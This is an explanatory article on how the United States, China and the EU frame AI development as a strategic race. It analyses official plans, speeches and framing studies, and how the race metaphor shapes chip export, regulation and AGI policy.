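# How governments frame AI development as a strategic race, and how this shapes policy

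## What it means to call AI development a race

Since 2017 many governments have described the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race between nations, which one country will win and the others will lose. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, put this starkly to an audience in Washington on 8 September 2026. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* reported that he therefore opposed pausing AI development: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause."

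Bessent's warning about China winning is an example of the race frame, which describes AI development as a contest between nations, with a rival, a prize for being first and a penalty for losing. His remark about pausing is a falling-behind argument, an argument that a government must adopt or drop some policy because otherwise a rival country will gain or extend a lead. The two usually appear together, but someone can believe that the United States and China are racing and still think that a particular safety rule would cause too little delay to matter.

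Vladimir Putin gave an early and famous statement of the frame on 1 September 2017, when he told Russian students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, reports that in the same talk Putin called a monopoly on AI strongly undesirable and offered to share Russian know-how with the whole world, as Russia does with nuclear technology. Some outlets nonetheless took his remark for a Russian plan of conquest. China published a national AI plan the same year, and other countries quickly followed. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) counts 49 countries with national AI strategies by the end of 2020 and 68 by the end of 2022.

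### The rival, the finish line, the lead and the loss

In Washington, the rival is nearly always China, yet the companies with the strongest models are American and compete hard against each other. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a blunt objection that the US–China race began as "a fiction", because a race needs two competitors trying to win and the strong form of the story comes almost entirely from the West. If that is right, an agreement among a few American companies would remove most of the pressure to hurry, without a treaty. But the objection concerns what Chinese leaders intend. A Chinese company could overtake an American one without anybody in Beijing calling it a race, so an American official who worries about capabilities will not be much reassured by how Chinese leaders describe the competition.

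The finish line is harder to define. Often it is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, or superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them. The second term has become ambiguous, because Donald Trump's administration now prefers "super intelligence" as its name for all AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). The White House's AI Action Plan of 2025 likens the contest to the space race. Critics of the comparison, writing on the legal and security site Lawfare, reply that AI has no endpoint like the space race's flag on the Moon. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) adds that victories in earlier races of this kind did not last long or mean much.

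AI good enough to do AI research could speed up the development of its own successors, in which case a small lead at the right moment would grow instead of shrinking. The all-or-nothing version of the race depends on this effect, or something like it, because otherwise the country in second place would get the same technology some months later.

People usually measure a lead, or gap, as the number of months one country's best models take to reach the level of another's on some stated measure. They compare frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts Chinese models about six and a half months behind American ones across dozens of tests. It also quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, who said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead" and concluded that "every month counts".

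In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, the research scholar Zilan Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need to slow down safely. Nobody had a clear answer, and the working answer seemed to be "the larger, the better". Part of the trouble is that people count other measures as part of the lead. Electricity, for instance, is useful for AI only with enough compute, the processing power (mostly from specialised chips) that developers use to train and run models. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much compute as China, yet some people take China's electricity generation, about twice that of the United States, as a sign that China will win.

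A lead in AI can also shrink because rivals can build on the leader's models. Some developers release open weights, publishing a model's trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Others use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. Ámbito's *EEUU manifestó su preocupación por China* explains that distillation is legitimate and common. The United States objects that Chinese companies use it to copy on a large scale. Bessent compared this to copying homework over somebody's shoulder and argued that a copier can close a gap without necessarily taking the lead. That seems right, but it seems at odds with his warning about China pulling away, since China would need some other way to get ahead.

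The predicted consequences of losing range from some lost sales to Bessent's warning that there would be no day after tomorrow, and speakers seldom say which they mean.

### Different races, different policies

Changing the finish line changes what a government should do.

| A race to... | Being ahead means... | Policy that follows |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | having the best frontier model first | speed up the leading companies, guard their secrets, deny chips to the rival |
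| Military use | armed forces that field reliable AI quickly | procurement, testing and training |
| Economic adoption | more firms and workers using AI well | skills, infrastructure, rules that users trust |
| Export markets | other countries running on your chips and models | sell widely, offer cheap or open models |

Some of these policies conflict. Export controls (legal limits on selling or giving foreigners access to listed goods, software or services) make sense in a sprint to AGI if they keep chips from the rival. In a race for export markets, the same controls send customers to competitors. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that denying American chips to China will also speed up the development of Chinese substitutes. In a sprint, any delay caused by regulation is a loss, but a rule that makes AI more reliable could help a country that wants hospitals and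 banks to use it.

Several analysts think Washington has picked the wrong race. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) contrasts the sprint to AGI with a marathon of diffusion, in which the use of AI spreads across an economy or to other countries, and recommends a national strategy for the marathon. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* counts five races and finds the United States narrowly ahead in the race for AGI but less secure in the others, which include races to integrate AI into national security bodies and into the economy, as well as a "race to the bottom".

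Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, argues that AI development is a first-past-the-post race for the United States and China, while everyone else can get AI that is good enough without building a frontier model. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) likewise describes countries competing through adoption and application. Späth says other states can wait because open models keep closing the gap to the frontier within months. But this makes the first-past-the-post claim harder to believe, because if followers reliably catch up in months, finishing first wins very little unless those months are decisive.

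### Arms race, innovation race, economic competition

In an arms race, states build up weapons in response to each other because each fears what the other could do with an advantage, so what makes one side safer endangers the other. An innovation race is a contest to discover or develop something first. Nobody knows in advance who will succeed, and the winner gains a head start, but the losers may still end up better off because they can use the invention too. In ordinary economic competition, which has no end point, firms and countries gain and lose customers while continuing to trade with their competitors.

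Most scholars who have considered the question reject "arms race" as a label for AI as a whole. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found broad agreement that the label doesn't fit because AI, unlike a missile, is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) had already compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine, and predicted many AI arms races instead of one. Diehl and Lambach (2022), in *(K)ein „AI Arms Race“?*, noted that the label persists anyway, and the Bennett School at Cambridge (2026) was still asking why.

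Hatz finds that scholars do accept the term for military applications, which are already in use. Späth reports that the Pentagon's Maven Smart System helped planners select more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours in February 2026, and that Ukrainian drones can lock onto a moving target and strike it after losing contact with their pilot. One would also want evidence that each side's programme is responding to the other's before calling this an arms race in the strict sense.

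Civilian and military AI overlap, however. According to Späth, Maven ran partly on Claude, the chatbot that the American company Anthropic sells to the public. A government that fears a rival's army therefore has some reason to care about the chatbots developed there too.

In *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025) reject the description of AI development as an arms race and propose "geopolitical innovation race" instead. In a summary of the underlying study, their research group, PEASEC, describes a middle ground in which governments treat innovation as a contribution to national security, mix economic and security interests with a desire for status, and rarely use existing opportunities to cooperate.

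### Securitisation

In international relations, securitisation means that an official moves an issue from ordinary politics to national survival, presenting it as a threat so grave that exceptional measures seem justified. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, applies the idea to AI, based on a review of 62 academic publications and a selection of policy documents. It distinguishes securitisation from militarisation, which is the use of military ideas and images ("arms race", "cold war") to describe relations between states.

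Securitisation can be warranted, even though the term sounds like an accusation. The case for it, as He and Heeks set it out, is that most AI has both civilian and military uses, that software is harder to contain within borders than missiles are, and that governments already spend heavily on military AI. The critics they review say that American officials exaggerate Chinese capabilities, that technology firms and defence contractors profit from the alarm, and that such talk makes cooperation on research and regulation harder.

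*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the race framing harms how officials make decisions. A question such as which tests a developer must run has many reasonable answers, and people can weigh them against cost. Once the question becomes whether the nation survives, there are only two answers, and one of them looks like surrender. This describes the mechanism well but does not settle whether the danger is real. Where it is real, some bluntness about survival may be appropriate.

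### Measuring how often people use the frame

*Mainframes*, published in August 2020 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the best-known attempt to measure how common the race frame is. The study examined more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI from 2012 to 2019, drawn from the news agency Reuters, the American defence site Defense One and the journal *Foreign Affairs*. It looked for any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors, including companies, and recorded whether the writer or speaker used it to motivate a change, explain the world or criticise the frame itself.

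The number of articles with the frame grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Most uses were explanatory. In the United States, those who used the frame to motivate change came mostly from the technology industry, the Senate and the Department of Defense. Abroad, the French and Russian governments were notable for using it this way.

*RheFrameDetect* (Ghosh and Loustaunau, 2021) describes software trained on articles that CSET supplied, and its details call for some caution. Reuters accounts for 3,496 of the 4,088 AI articles from the three outlets. Only 293 articles, about 7%, contain the frame, so any trend rests on fewer than 40 articles a year. Just one of the 293 is from Foreign Affairs. Annotators who labelled the same texts independently agreed on 97% of documents and 87% of paragraphs. But if only about one item in fourteen contains the frame, two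 people labelling at random at that rate would agree about 87% of the time. The agreement on documents is well above that level, but the agreement on paragraphs, if it is a plain percentage, may be little better than chance. The definition was also loose, since the annotation guidance counts a sentence about China outpacing others in 5G, the mobile phone standard, as an example of the frame.

*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), a larger follow-up, used keyword searches instead of human readers. It covered 7.9 million articles from 2012 to 2020, of which 125,567 mentioned AI. Competition was the most common of the four frames tested, with 1,702 occurrences, ahead of mass unemployment (688), an economic gold rush (670) and killer robots (480). Still, more than 95% of the AI articles used none of the four. Press releases from PR Newswire made up 28% of the AI articles,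 and the corpus left out The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post. The search also did not separate rivalry between states from rivalry between companies, and Google was the organisation that appeared most often alongside the competition frame.

Both studies end before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so they are dated. They also count journalism, while governments' own documents matter more for policy. *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* (Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, 2026) reconstructs the stories in American, Chinese and EU strategy papers. Its results suggest that the United States and China are in an intensifying race, possibly motivated by status, and that the EU mostly stays out of it and tries to lead on norms and standards. This kind of close reading catches meaning that keywords miss, but it depends more on the reader's judgement.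 *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) criticizes research on AI metaphors for inconsistent definitions and methods, and the 5G example suggests this criticism is fair.

### Judging a race argument

Counting how often people use race language cannot show whether it influenced anyone. In a dispute over chips or regulation, a researcher must first establish that somebody with influence over the decision made the race argument. It is harder to establish that the argument changed the outcome, since officials have other reasons for what they do. The Straits Times noted that Bessent's remarks in September seemed to be aimed at Americans who object to data centres near their homes. By contrast, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a report that senior officials under President Biden returned to China in every private conversation about AI, whatever they said in public, which is some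 evidence that they were sincere.

Governments can base policy on a perceived race even when its premises are false. He and Heeks quote a passage about how American officials during the Cold War made policy based on a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Both gaps later turned out to be fictional.

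## How the United States and China state their aims

On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published a national AI strategy titled "Winning the Race". Three days later, at a conference in Shanghai, China's premier, Li Qiang, announced a plan that does not mention a race or name a rival. The American document is mostly a list of tasks for federal agencies, while the Chinese one is an appeal to other governments, so the difference in tone does not by itself show that one country is combative and the other cooperative. Beijing's instructions to its own officials, published a month later, are more comparable to the American strategy.

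### Two plans in one week

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) begins with the claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios, his then AI czar David Sacks, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed the introduction. They predict that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. If the race has a finish line, it is therefore a market position in which other countries build on American chips, models and applications. The introduction does not mention AGI, which suggests that AGI is not the goal.

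The introduction doesn't name China either, referring only to "competitors". China appears later, in recommendations that officials test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and resist Chinese influence in international bodies. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, summarised the policy on the day of its release as a race with China.

To speed up innovation, the White House wants agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when they decide how much AI-related funding to give it. It also wants faster permits for data centres, chip factories and power plants. Abroad, the Commerce Department is to collect proposals from groups of companies for "full-stack" export packages, which bundle hardware, models, software, applications and standards. The White House justifies these exports by the risk of falling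 behind, warning that if Americans fail to meet other countries' demand, those countries will turn to America's rivals. Alongside these packages, it recommends stricter enforcement of chip export controls, and tariffs on allies that sell adversaries products that American companies are barred from selling them.

The plan treats safety mainly as a matter of national security. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, is to test frontier models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making biological and other weapons. The plan's rationale is that because America leads, the dangers in its models today are a preview of what its adversaries will soon have. This is a rare case in which framing AI as a race supports more testing.

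The passage on adoption in America's AI Action Plan differs in tone from the rest of the document, and much of it could appear in a Chinese plan with little editing. The plan says the bottleneck is not necessarily a shortage of models or tools but slow adoption by large organisations, and it singles out health care. It also calls for regular comparisons of how fast American and rival militaries are adopting AI.

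The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 13 points and describes AI as an "international public good". It calls on countries to build data centres and clean power, share datasets, and set up cross-border open-source communities. It asks the leading AI countries to help the Global South with infrastructure, joint laboratories and training. It also proposes regular safety assessments of AI in public services, a system for testing risks, and ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse. The plan sets no targets for these measures and defines no end point.

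The request that countries "reduce and remove technology barriers" is pointed, because the best-known barrier of this kind is the American ban on selling advanced chips to China.

The two governments disagree most plainly about who should write the rules. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance and wants the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, to have a role in technical standards. The White House lists both among the bodies that have proposed AI frameworks, and complains that too many of these efforts are burdensome, promote cultural agendas at odds with American values, or reflect the influence of Chinese companies.

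### How Washington's finish line moved

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was not sufficiently prepared for Chinese competition. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the commission asked for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, more federal research money, closer ties between the military and commercial developers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Fear that China would catch up in a technology with military uses was reason enough to support this programme, even for people who did not believe in AGI.

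That changed under President Biden, especially after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. According to Transformer, three ideas became popular in Washington: that AGI was near ("short timelines"), that it would arrive suddenly ("fast takeoff"), and that whoever had it first would dominate permanently ("decisive strategic advantage"). An official needs all three to conclude that every month matters. If AGI is decades away, the country that is behind has time to catch up. If it arrives gradually, that country can see what is happening and respond. If it confers no lasting power, coming second does little harm. Officials who accepted all three had a strong reason to make slowing China an aim in itself, and they used restrictions on chips to do it.

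Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Several of his advisers rejected the first of the three ideas. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction". Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's. Rubio, in the White House (2025) announcement of the Action Plan, likewise wanted the world to continue "to run on American technology".

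Within about four years, the goal of the race changed from AGI to something like market share, and some of the policies reversed, while the rival and the urgency stayed the same. This could mean that the race is an excuse. R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, leans towards that view. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026), he described the race in American politics as closer to an after-the-fact rationalisation of policy. But the record is also consistent with both administrations sincerely fearing China and disagreeing about what to do.

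The Trump administration's account of the stakes has also changed. Bessent's warning in September 2026 that there would be no "day after tomorrow" is hard to read as a remark about market share. He had sounded calmer in a clip that the Brookings podcast played that June, in which he described China as trailing substantially and said that the United States wanted to keep its lead. In another clip, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the country could not lose "the AI arms race". The government has since adopted "super intelligence" as a name for all AI, which does not clarify its goal.

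### China's plans from 2017 to 2026

In its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), China's State Council, the country's cabinet, described AI as "a new focus of international competition" and wanted China to build a first-mover advantage. China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The core AI industry was to grow from more than 150 billion yuan by 2020 to more than a trillion by 2030.

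The council's plan contains most elements of the race frame. The council treated "the world's major developed countries" as rivals, accusing them of trying to seize the initiative, and it sought leadership in a technology that it expected to transform the economy and national defence. It also admitted that China was behind in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to this plan, which is plausible because the plan set a date by which China hoped to lead.

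Whether the 2017 plan was about AGI depends on how one translates *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean artificial general intelligence or just AI with general uses. The term appears in a phrase about mathematical models and theory. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, treats its use there as the start of a national AGI policy. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* considers "general-purpose AI" a safe reading for 2017. The plan's main goals are the same under either translation, because they concern the general level of Chinese theory, technology and industry.

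China's domestic counterpart to the American plan appeared in August 2025. In *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually shortened to AI+, the State Council told local governments and ministries to work AI into six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The "penetration rate" of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) and smart devices, including phones, cars, robots and wearables, is to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The council did not explain how this rate is calculated, so officials could fairly easily claim to have met the targets. By 2035 China is to have a fully "intelligent" economy and society.

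AI+ does not mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer points out. It does have sections on AI chips, new model architectures and the engineering of very large computing clusters. Beijing evidently cares about frontier AI, but the plan's dates and numbers all concern adoption.

In China's 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which covers the years to 2030, the government undertakes to explore paths towards *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a term that may not mean exactly the same as AGI. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, identifies this as the term's first appearance in a major national policy document since a brief mention at a Politburo session in 2023. It describes the wording as deliberately cautious, with no date and no commitment to one route. A participant in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year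 plan* observed that the subject gets less than half a sentence in 140 pages.

ChinaTalk nevertheless argues that the innocent reading of 2017 no longer works, because the new plan distinguishes AGI from general-purpose large models. This is a good point, since Chinese companies already sell general-purpose models and the government hardly needs to explore a path towards them. The plan's half-sentence on AGI probably refers to something more ambitious, even if the drafters did not have the Silicon Valley idea of AGI in mind.

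Most of the AI material in the Five-Year Plan concerns subjects other than AGI, and much of it repeats AI+ almost word for word. According to the newsletter, the previous plan, for 2021 to 2025, treated AI primarily as a field of frontier research, whereas the new one focuses on putting it to productive use. If Chinese leaders had recently made AGI their main goal, the emphasis would probably have shifted towards frontier research instead. The new plan gives more space to safety, with provisions for registering algorithms, assessing security and responding to emergencies, but the only specific dangers it names are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy.

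Readers of the same plan had different impressions of its tone. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the tone on AI "remarkably subdued". MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reported that many researchers noticed an air of confidence, and highlighted a promise of "extraordinary measures" to support China's bid for leadership in AI and other technologies. These impressions are easier to reconcile if, as Chan's *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) says, the extraordinary measures focus on semiconductors. Chinese planners write urgently about ending their reliance on American chips, but much more calmly about AGI.

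### Is China racing to AGI?

ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate between a believer and a sceptic, separates three questions about China and AGI: whether policymakers are committed to it, whether the leading laboratories think it is feasible and near, and whether investors are paying for it. The answers to these questions may differ.

The sceptics have a good case that Chinese policymakers are not racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who wrote the paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction", calls the race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". His essay for The Wire China, *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025), describes the story of a US–China race to AGI as powerful but misleading. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that the Communist Party has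 long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals in five years' time, and that AI+ fits this habit. Kyle Chan of Brookings testified to a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI. He said they want a general-purpose technology that will boost manufacturing, health care, research and government services, and that Chinese military and security agencies want it too.

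The sceptics also look at how the Chinese state has used its computing power. In Silicon Valley's conception, AGI comes from training ever larger models on enormous numbers of chips. A government short of advanced chips that wanted to reach AGI first would have to take chips from many companies and concentrate them in one or two projects. Transformer reports no concerted move to do this in China. The AI+ plan does provide for a better-coordinated national computing network, but the network would share capacity among many users rather than reserve it for one. How a state allocates its chips is better evidence of its aims than the wording of any plan, because concentrating them would be expensive and difficult to hide.

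The lack of centralised compute in China is weaker evidence against a Chinese race to AGI than it seems, because the US government has not centralised compute either. American companies buy it themselves, and they are the ones trying to build AGI. Official plans are also a weak guide to a race that private companies are running, even in China, where the state directs companies much more than in America. A Chinese analyst who read the introduction of the Action Plan the way sceptics read Chinese plans would find nothing about AGI and a great deal about spreading American technology, and might wrongly conclude that the United States, including OpenAI and Anthropic, was not racing to AGI.

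Some Chinese companies do want AGI. Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, has called it a certainty and named artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal, according to Johnson. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have stated similar ambitions. The sceptics accept this but point out that Chinese companies are spending much less than American ones. Chan compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. If only compute and the race to AGI mattered, Chan told the committee, the United States would have the decisive advantage.

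But a laboratory with a small budget may want to spend more than it can afford. Chan himself attributes the Chinese emphasis on efficiency and adoption partly to American chip controls and a shortage of capital, and partly to Beijing's priorities. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make no sense for Chinese laboratories with so few chips. If scarcity is the main explanation, the restraint could end once chips and capital are easier to get, but if Beijing's priorities are, more chips would mostly mean more AI in factories and hospitals. American policymakers want to know which explanation matters more, and neither side in this debate has shown it.

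Johnson, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, gives the fullest reply to the sceptics. He argues that frontier research and diffusion are two parts of a single Chinese strategy. In his view, wide use brings in revenue and political support, while frontier research secures control over the technology. If he is right, evidence that China wants diffusion is not evidence that it doesn't want AGI.

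Johnson's evidence varies a lot in quality. In 2020 Beijing's city government and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and in 2023 the city adopted measures for exploring new paths to AGI. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2018 that AI was a strategic lever for winning the initiative in global technological competition, and in April 2025 he urged it to seize the opportunity and "win the advantage". These examples show ambition, public money and a competitive attitude at the top. But Johnson also counts an application contest in Inner Mongolia that attracted more than 120 companies, and a ministry meeting about large models in manufacturing. He reads AGI ambitions into Xi's 2018 speech, though he acknowledges that Xi did not use the term. Much of this looks like ordinary industrial policy unless *tongyong rengong zhineng* always means AGI,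 which is disputed.

Even the Beijing institute pursues AGI differently from the Americans. According to Transformer, the institute's director, Zhu Songchun, doubts that scaling up language models will lead to AGI and thinks that a truly general intelligence must be able to act in the physical world. ChinaTalk finds the same inclination among Chinese scientists more widely. It describes their work on AGI as a bottom-up movement that is gradually gaining influence among top policymakers, rather than a Manhattan Project. It also says Chinese laboratories may already be taking what Americans would recognise as steps towards AGI without using the name. An American official watching for one gigantic data centre could therefore miss a Chinese push for AGI through robotics.

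Any government's published plans may conceal what it intends, and another plan could not settle the matter. But if that makes plans worthless as evidence, people cannot quote Xi to prove that China is racing. Conduct is a better guide. Leading Chinese developers release their models' weights and describe their methods in detailed technical reports, which is hard to reconcile with a secret race, though they could stop doing so.

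There are also fewer independent sceptics than there appear to be. Transformer's article draws on a paper that its author was writing with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two are largely one source. Chan's testimony and the newsletter's close reading of the Five-Year Plan are separate.

The Chinese government wants to lead the world in AI and be independent of American suppliers. It has recently added AGI to the list of things worth exploring, but "racing to AGI" seems too strong a description of what it is doing. It was always doubtful that Chinese companies were indifferent to AGI, and since March 2026 it has been harder to argue that the government is.

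### Cooperation as a way of competing

China offered to cooperate on AI both before and after its July 2025 action plan. ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) traces that plan to Xi's October 2023 initiative and interprets it as a sign of China's ambition to shape global rules as competition intensifies. In the Five-Year Plan, Beijing promised to promote a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, the state planning commission and other departments issued another plan for international cooperation, with measures to expand access to data, computing power and open-source AI, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

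When a Chinese company releases open weights, developers abroad can adapt them for free and build products and skills around them. Some later become customers of Chinese cloud providers, which are expanding in emerging markets. A country whose technology is widely used also has more say over technical standards. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and that Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* interprets the Five-Year Plan as a bid for geopolitical leverage as well as growth. A JPMorganChase report describes the United States as betting on frontier capability to win the AI competition, and China as betting on adoption and scale.

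Edelman told the Brookings podcast that China had used the same strategy in 5G. He blamed the American defeat on standardisation, manufacturing and too little major investment when it mattered, and recalled how American security officials despaired at having to rely on hardware made elsewhere.

The White House takes a similar view. It writes that open models could become global standards and therefore have "geostrategic value", and it offers the full American technology stack to any country willing to join an American alliance. Both governments want the rest of the world to build on their technology, though China offers its technology as a public good.

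The Chinese offer still has value. A hospital in a poor country benefits from a capable free model whatever Beijing's motives are, and a state can want both influence and safer AI. A more useful test is whether China would accept a rule that restricted it, such as foreign inspection of its laboratories or a limit on releasing dangerous models. The governance plan contains no such commitment. Its closest proposal is for platforms on which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments, which could become valuable if somebody worked out the details.

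American race language may also make it harder to argue for caution in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at the conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant there said the plan's first line made life very difficult for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one anecdote, but the mechanism is plausible, because Chinese opponents of regulation could cite an American declaration of a race for dominance to support their case.

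Official texts give the following picture of the two positions.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Global dominance, with other countries using American technology | AI throughout the economy by 2035, independence in chips, world leadership |
| Rival | "Competitors" and "adversaries", in practice China | None in the 2025 governance plan; "major developed countries" in 2017 |
| Pace | Faster than competitors, with fewer rules | Fast adoption with dated targets; no date for AGI |
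| Openness | Encourages open weights but leaves the choice to developers; restricts chip exports | Promotes open source at home and abroad; wants fewer technology barriers |
| Safety | Tests frontier models for national security risks; opposes burdensome rules | Registration, risk assessment and emergency response; wants the UN to lead on global rules |

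## The European Union and other governments that speak of catching up

The US and Chinese governments each want the rest of the world to build on their technology. Few other governments expect to produce the best frontier model, yet many still speak of a race and the danger of being late.

Governments that speak of catching up may fear losing to a rival or depending on a foreign supplier. If they are worried about what a rival will do with better AI, they try to get ahead or to hold the rival back. The concern with dependence is that the supplier, which may be an ally, will raise prices, change its terms or cut off access. A country need not come first to protect itself against this, because a second supplier or a good open model may be enough.

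The European Union has both fears, and it has also long wanted to regulate AI. Its AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, bans some practices and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or AI used as a safety component in a medical device. In 2026, the EU postponed many of those requirements days before they were due to apply.

### Vance in Paris

In February 2025 France hosted an international AI summit, with India as co-host. US Vice President JD Vance told the audience that he had not come to talk about AI safety but "to talk about AI opportunity" (GZERO Media, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, 2025). He said excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (CBS News, *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris*).

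This part of Vance's argument is about growth and doesn't depend on a rival, since overregulation would do the same damage if China did not exist. He turned to rivalry when he warned allies against cheap, subsidised technology from authoritarian regimes, citing surveillance cameras and 5G equipment. He also promised that the United States would remain the partner of choice for other countries. He was in effect advising Europeans to regulate less and buy American technology.

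Much of Vance's criticism concerned EU rules other than the AI Act. VOA reports that he attacked the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and the EU's privacy rules, which he said meant endless compliance costs for smaller firms. According to Bloomberg's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* (2025), he also said that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. Vance was not a neutral adviser, since those companies would gain from looser European rules. He could still be right about the burden on small firms, which have fewer lawyers than large companies such as Google.

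French President Emmanuel Macron closed the summit by defending regulation. He argued that people have to trust AI before they will use it, and that "we need these rules for artificial intelligence to progress". Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (the EU's executive), spoke the same day without mentioning Vance. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), she rejected the idea that Europe was late, because global leadership was "still up for grabs". She wanted Europe to focus on using AI in industry, where she thought it could lead. She defended the AI Act as a single set of safety rules in place of 27 national ones, and then promised to cut red tape.

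Both sides thought Europe should hurry, and von der Leyen agreed that some of the burden should go. They disagreed about whether safety rules slow the adoption of AI or speed it up by making people trust it. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, cites some scholars who find that certain transparency requirements may affect innovation and others who argue that the Act sets "guardrails, not barriers". These are mostly predictions, because nobody has yet observed companies working under the high-risk rules.

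The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing declaration, which China, India and France signed.

### The AI Continent Action Plan

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) declared that the EU was determined to become "a global leader" in AI and that the race for leadership was "far from over". It proposed up to five "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 advanced AI processors, compared with up to 25,000 in the best of the EU's existing AI supercomputers. The Commission expected the next generation of models to be a step towards AGI, and wanted Europe to help advance the frontier in that direction. The plan discussed AGI more openly than the introduction to the White House's own plan did that July.

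The money was less impressive than the headline figures suggested. Von der Leyen had announced an effort to mobilise €200 billion, but investors and companies had pledged €150 billion of that. She also described €10 billion for "AI factories", smaller computing centres for start-ups and researchers, as the largest public investment in AI in the world. In the Commission's plan, that sum also covers supercomputers and is spread over 2021 to 2027. Microsoft spent about eight times that amount in 2025. ECFR's *Back to the future* (2025) welcomed the plan but judged that it did not effectively address Europe's AI bottlenecks.

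The European Commission also wanted "strategic autonomy". It proposed that public buyers favour European suppliers in critical sectors, and that Europe design and eventually manufacture its own AI processors. Europe had a recent reason to worry about supply, even from an ally. The Biden administration had restricted exports of AI chips to some EU countries, and Bloomberg reported that European officials were pressing Trump to reverse the decision. Europe could solve that problem with a reliable supply of processors, but not by finishing ahead of China.

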